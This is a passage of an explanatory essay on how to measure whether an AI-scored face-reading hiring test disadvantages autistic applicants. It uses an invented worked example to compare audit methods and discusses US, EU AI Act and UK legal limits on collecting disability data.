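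The panel's result also depends on how closely the testers resemble real applicants. Some autistic volunteers may have done similar tasks during their diagnosis, which could improve their scores. Volunteers recruited through a support organisation may find faces harder to read than most autistic applicants do. The testers have nothing at stake, so they may be calmer than applicants or try less hard.

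Synthetic personas can't measure this gap. A language model prompted to play an autistic applicant could label the photographs, but its score would depend on how well it reads images and on its assumptions about autism. The evaluator can still check how the company's software treats a stated diagnosis. If a model summarises each application for a recruiter, for example, the evaluator can give it two applications with the same test score that are identical except that one mentions autism. Even if the software treated both the same way, the test could still fail 60% of autistic applicants.

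An evaluator who monitors outcomes without knowing who is autistic sees a pass rate of 59.4% instead of 60%. Nobody would notice the difference, because chance alone moves the pass rate of 10,000 people by about half a point. Complaints might be more useful. If 1% of the people who failed complained, the company would receive about 41 complaints, two of them from autistic applicants. That is far too few to test whether autistic people are over-represented, but if both mentioned the faces, someone might look at the test again. Requests for adjustments could raise the same concern earlier.

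In a barrier review, a reviewer who knows that some autistic people find faces hard to read would ask, before anyone takes the test, whether the job requires reading faces. That question is also central to the ADA's rule on tests that screen out disabled people. The reviewer couldn't tell whether the gap was 2 points or 20, but the other methods, used alone, can't show whether part of the gap reflects a difference in ability to do the job.

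| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Likely error | Burden on disabled people | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy inference | Real applicants' results, grouped by a guess | 210 of the 300 autistic applicants | Too small a gap if errors are random, otherwise either way | No time, but a health label they may not have agreed to | After launch, with access to health or benefit records |
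| Self-identification panel | Results of people who say they are autistic | People who don't volunteer or don't know they are autistic | Either way | Time and disclosure to a researcher | Before or after launch |
| Synthetic persona | The software's response to a stated diagnosis | How autistic people do on the test | False reassurance | Almost none | Before launch and after each update |
| Outcome monitoring without disability data | The overall pass rate, requests and complaints | The gap itself | False reassurance | High, because people are harmed first and then have to complain | After launch |
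| Barrier review | The test's content and the job's demands | The size of the gap | Missed barriers, or concern about harmless features | Small, unless disabled reviewers work unpaid | Before launch and after each change |

### Checking a proxy against a panel

The methods have different weaknesses, so an evaluator can use one to check another. Suppose the 100 autistic panel members let the evaluator run the proxy on their medical claims, and it identifies 30 of the members. The proxy's estimated sensitivity is then 30%, accurate to within about 9 percentage points.

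To correct the 9-point gap, the evaluator also needs to know how many of the 187 flagged applicants are autistic. The evaluator can't reliably estimate this from the 100 non-autistic members, because the proxy would flag only about one of them. The evaluator could instead calculate it from an assumed rate of autism among applicants, but the result is sensitive to that assumption.

| Assumed share of applicants who are autistic | Corrected gap |
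|---|---|
| 2% | 30 points |
| 3% | 20 points |
| 4% | 15 points |

A better solution is to run the proxy on a few thousand non-autistic people, who are easier to find and don't have to take the face test.

The evaluator can also use the panel to check whether the proxy's errors are related to passing, by comparing the pass rate of the 30 autistic members the proxy found with that of the 70 it missed. With so few people, only a difference of more than about 20 points would be distinguishable from chance. A larger panel could reveal smaller differences, but an evaluator who had one might prefer to rely on it alone. Even if the correction is exactly right, the proxy's estimate has a standard error of about 8 points, slightly larger than the panel's, despite using results from 50 times as many people.

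The comparison is still worthwhile because the proxy covers real job applicants. If the panel and the corrected proxy both show a gap of about 20 points, the gap is less likely to be due to unusual volunteers on the panel.

### Test inputs from real experience

Panel members can also help an evaluator write better synthetic inputs. Suppose several autistic testers report that they chose the right emotion but needed twice as long. The evaluator could take the recorded answers of 100 testers, double the response times in a copy, and run both versions through the scoring model. If the slower copies get lower scores, the model is penalising slow answers, and the developer can remove that penalty.

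This avoids asking a language model to imagine what an autistic person would do, but the evaluator still needs the panel to find out how many autistic people answer slowly.

A panel is also a good way to compare the test with an alternative. *Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem* (Aboulafia and Claypool, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the American Association of People with Disabilities, recommends that employers choose the least discriminatory way of measuring the essential functions of a job. In the invented example, panel members could take both the face test and a practice call with an upset customer. If autistic members did much better on the call, and the call predicted job performance at least as well, the company would have little reason to keep the face test.

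The guidance also recommends looking for barriers throughout the life of a selection procedure and auditing automated tools before and after deployment. This supports starting with a barrier review, then having a panel measure the problems found, and continuing to monitor after launch. The employment recommendations do not specify how an auditor would learn who is disabled. In an earlier report, Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor partly fill this gap by arguing for disability data.

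Aboulafia and Claypool want employers to give applicants specific notice of the tools they will use. This would make monitoring more informative, because an applicant who knows that a test involves reading faces can ask for an adjustment before failing it.

They also propose letting disabled people opt out of a tool that an employer can't make accessible, and requiring employers to offer an accessible alternative. That would protect applicants, but it could mislead an evaluator who looked only at people who took the test. If 100 of the 180 autistic applicants who would have failed used the alternative instead, 120 of the remaining 200 would pass. That is 60%, the same pass rate as everyone else's, even though the test hadn't changed. The evaluator should therefore compare results for the whole selection procedure, including the alternative.

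### What American employers may ask

The ADA bars employers from asking about disability before making an offer, which rules out the simplest solution, asking all 10,000 applicants whether they are autistic. After a conditional offer, an employer may ask, as long as it asks everyone entering the same type of job. Once someone has started work, any question about disability must be job-related and necessary for the business.

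Federal contractors used to ask about disability on a standard form, which was due to be discontinued on 21 September 2026, according to the National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* (2026). The U.S. Department of Labor ended the requirement to ask, arguing that the ADA restricts the employer's act of asking, so a question is prohibited even if answering is voluntary. It rejected anonymous and aggregated surveys for the same reason, and added that anonymity is hard to guarantee when few people apply.

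Other authorities have disagreed. Under EEOC guidance, the ADA does not restrict these questions when contractors need them for affirmative action, and a federal appeals court upheld the earlier requirement in 2014. The department replies that it owes no deference to the guidance and that the court relied on a legal doctrine the Supreme Court has since overruled. The department has not forbidden contractors to ask, but it leaves the legal judgement to them, which gives a cautious employer a good reason not to ask.

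Asking people whether they are autistic after offering them a job would reveal only a little about the face test. Suppose everyone who passed got an offer and answered truthfully. Of those 5,940 people, 120, or 2%, would say they were autistic. If the evaluator knew that 3% of applicants were autistic, they could conclude that autistic people passed about two thirds as often as the average applicant. But if the true share of applicants was also 2%, the same answers would mean there was no gap. New employees who didn't disclose their autism would also make the test look worse than it was, since the evaluator couldn't distinguish them from autistic applicants who had been rejected.

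An outside researcher can avoid the problem by recruiting a panel of people who aren't applying to the company. The Labor Department recommends barrier reviews, which are sensible whatever the law allows. It suggests removing nonessential job requirements, checking that online assessments work with assistive technology, and telling every applicant how to request an adjustment.

The law is less clear if an employer infers disability from records instead of asking. The department's argument is about asking questions, so the employer might claim that the ban doesn't apply. But the employer would then hold a list of inferred diagnoses, and a rejected applicant on the list would have reason to suspect that it had affected the decision.

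### Health data and the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the main obstacle is data protection law. Information about a person's disability usually counts as health data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) from the European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations. A guess that someone is autistic is also information about their health, so an evaluator should treat the results of proxy inference as carefully as recorded health data.

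The EU's AI Act creates an exception for testing AI systems for bias. The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, which include systems used in hiring. A 2026 amendment, often called the AI Omnibus, moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Both the developer of the face test and the company using it could now rely on the exception.

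The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) allows them to process sensitive data only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. They must meet six conditions:

- They can't detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- They limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
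- They control and document who has access to it.
- They don't let other parties have it.
- They delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- They record why they needed it and why other data would not have been enough.

The face test shows how these conditions might work. Synthetic data isn't a substitute, because invented applicants can't be used to find out how autistic people do on the test. But a regulator could ask why the company didn't use a panel of consenting volunteers. The company might reply that a panel of 200 people could only place the gap between 6 and 34 points. That reply would be weaker if the company could easily have recruited more people.

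EDF emphasises that Article 4a allows organisations to use sensitive data without consent. This may matter less for hiring than it sounds, because if nobody recorded which applicants are autistic, the company must still ask them or get the information from somewhere else. The exception is most useful for data the company already has, such as requests for adjustments. These requests would cover only people willing to tell the company about their autism, who may do better or worse than other autistic applicants.

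The exception also may not cover every test. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The model in the example probably qualifies. A test that only counted correct answers against a fixed key might not. If it didn't, Article 4a wouldn't help an evaluator investigate it, even if the gap were large.

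The Act bans most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. That ban probably doesn't cover the face test, because the applicants interpret other people's expressions and the software doesn't analyse theirs. Aboulafia and Claypool describe video interview tools that measure candidates' facial movements, and warn that these may misread the face of someone with Tourette's syndrome or the eye movements of someone who is blind. If these tools infer emotions, the ban is more relevant to them than to the face test.

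### Permission before duty

The amendment also postponed the duty to look for bias. The rules for high-risk hiring systems were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, the developer of the face test may use sensitive data to look for a gap, but these rules don't require it to look. Article 4a also creates no duty for employers that only use the test.

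EDF objects to this combination. It accepts that organisations must find and correct bias, but argues that the amendment gives them access to sensitive data while leaving them to decide whether they need it. It also fears that organisations will reuse the data, and that disabled people will supply valuable recordings of their speech or signing without pay or control. European networks of equality and human rights bodies have warned that the change could make large-scale collection of sensitive data normal.

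The Council replies in its text that detecting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. The face test gives this argument some support. Suppose half of the autistic applicants agree to share their status and pass 55% of the time, while the other half pass 25%. An evaluator who used only data from those who agreed would find a gap of 5 points instead of 20. Processing data without consent would fix this only if the company already knew which other applicants were autistic, and it usually wouldn't. When an attribute is unrecorded, it therefore makes more sense to give people good reasons to take part than to override their refusal.

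Some of EDF's concerns also depend on enforcement. In January 2026, EU data protection authorities asked lawmakers to limit the exception clearly, allow its use only when strictly necessary, and attach strong safeguards (National Law Review, 2026). The final text includes the strict necessity test and detailed safeguards, but these protect people only if someone checks that companies follow them. The law may change again, because a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before EU lawmakers in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

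British law gives an evaluator less reason to insist on a group rate. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, explain that someone claiming indirect discrimination may use statistics but doesn't have to. The claimant must show that a practice puts both them and others who share their characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The employer can then defend the practice as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The claimant doesn't have to explain why the practice has this effect. A panel's result could therefore support a claim about the face test even if nobody understood why autistic people failed, and a barrier review could support one without any pass rates.

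### Keeping answers away from the employer

Many applicants would be more willing to disclose autism if the company never saw their answers. The company could give each applicant a random code and send an independent custodian only the codes and the test results. Applicants would then enter their codes on the custodian's website and say whether they were autistic. The custodian would calculate the pass rates, return only group totals and delete the individual answers.

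This arrangement might not be legal everywhere. In the United States, the Labor Department would probably object if the company invited applicants to answer before it made them an offer, because the department treats even an anonymous survey as a prohibited question. In the EU, Article 4a forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data, so a company that already held the answers could have trouble passing them to an outside custodian. It would be safer for the custodian to collect them directly, with each person's explicit consent.

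Totals can also reveal individual answers. A company with 40 applicants would have about one autistic applicant on average, so publishing a pass rate for the group could expose that person. If the custodian adopted Tomar's minimum of 25 people per group, a company would need more than 800 applicants to expect a result for autistic people. Smaller employers that use the same test could pool their data. The custodian should also avoid frequent updates. If only one person applied between two reports, the change in the totals would reveal that person's answer.

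Consent means little unless people can refuse without harming their application. Asking after the hiring decision makes this easier to believe, but rejected applicants may be less willing to help the company. The invitation should explain who will hold the answers, how they will be used and when they will be deleted.

It should also explain that answering is not a request for an adjustment. Otherwise, an applicant who tells the custodian they are autistic might assume that the company knows and will change the next stage of the process. Someone who agrees to the custodian's bias check hasn't agreed to let the developer train its next model on their answers, so the developer should ask for that separately and offer to pay for it.
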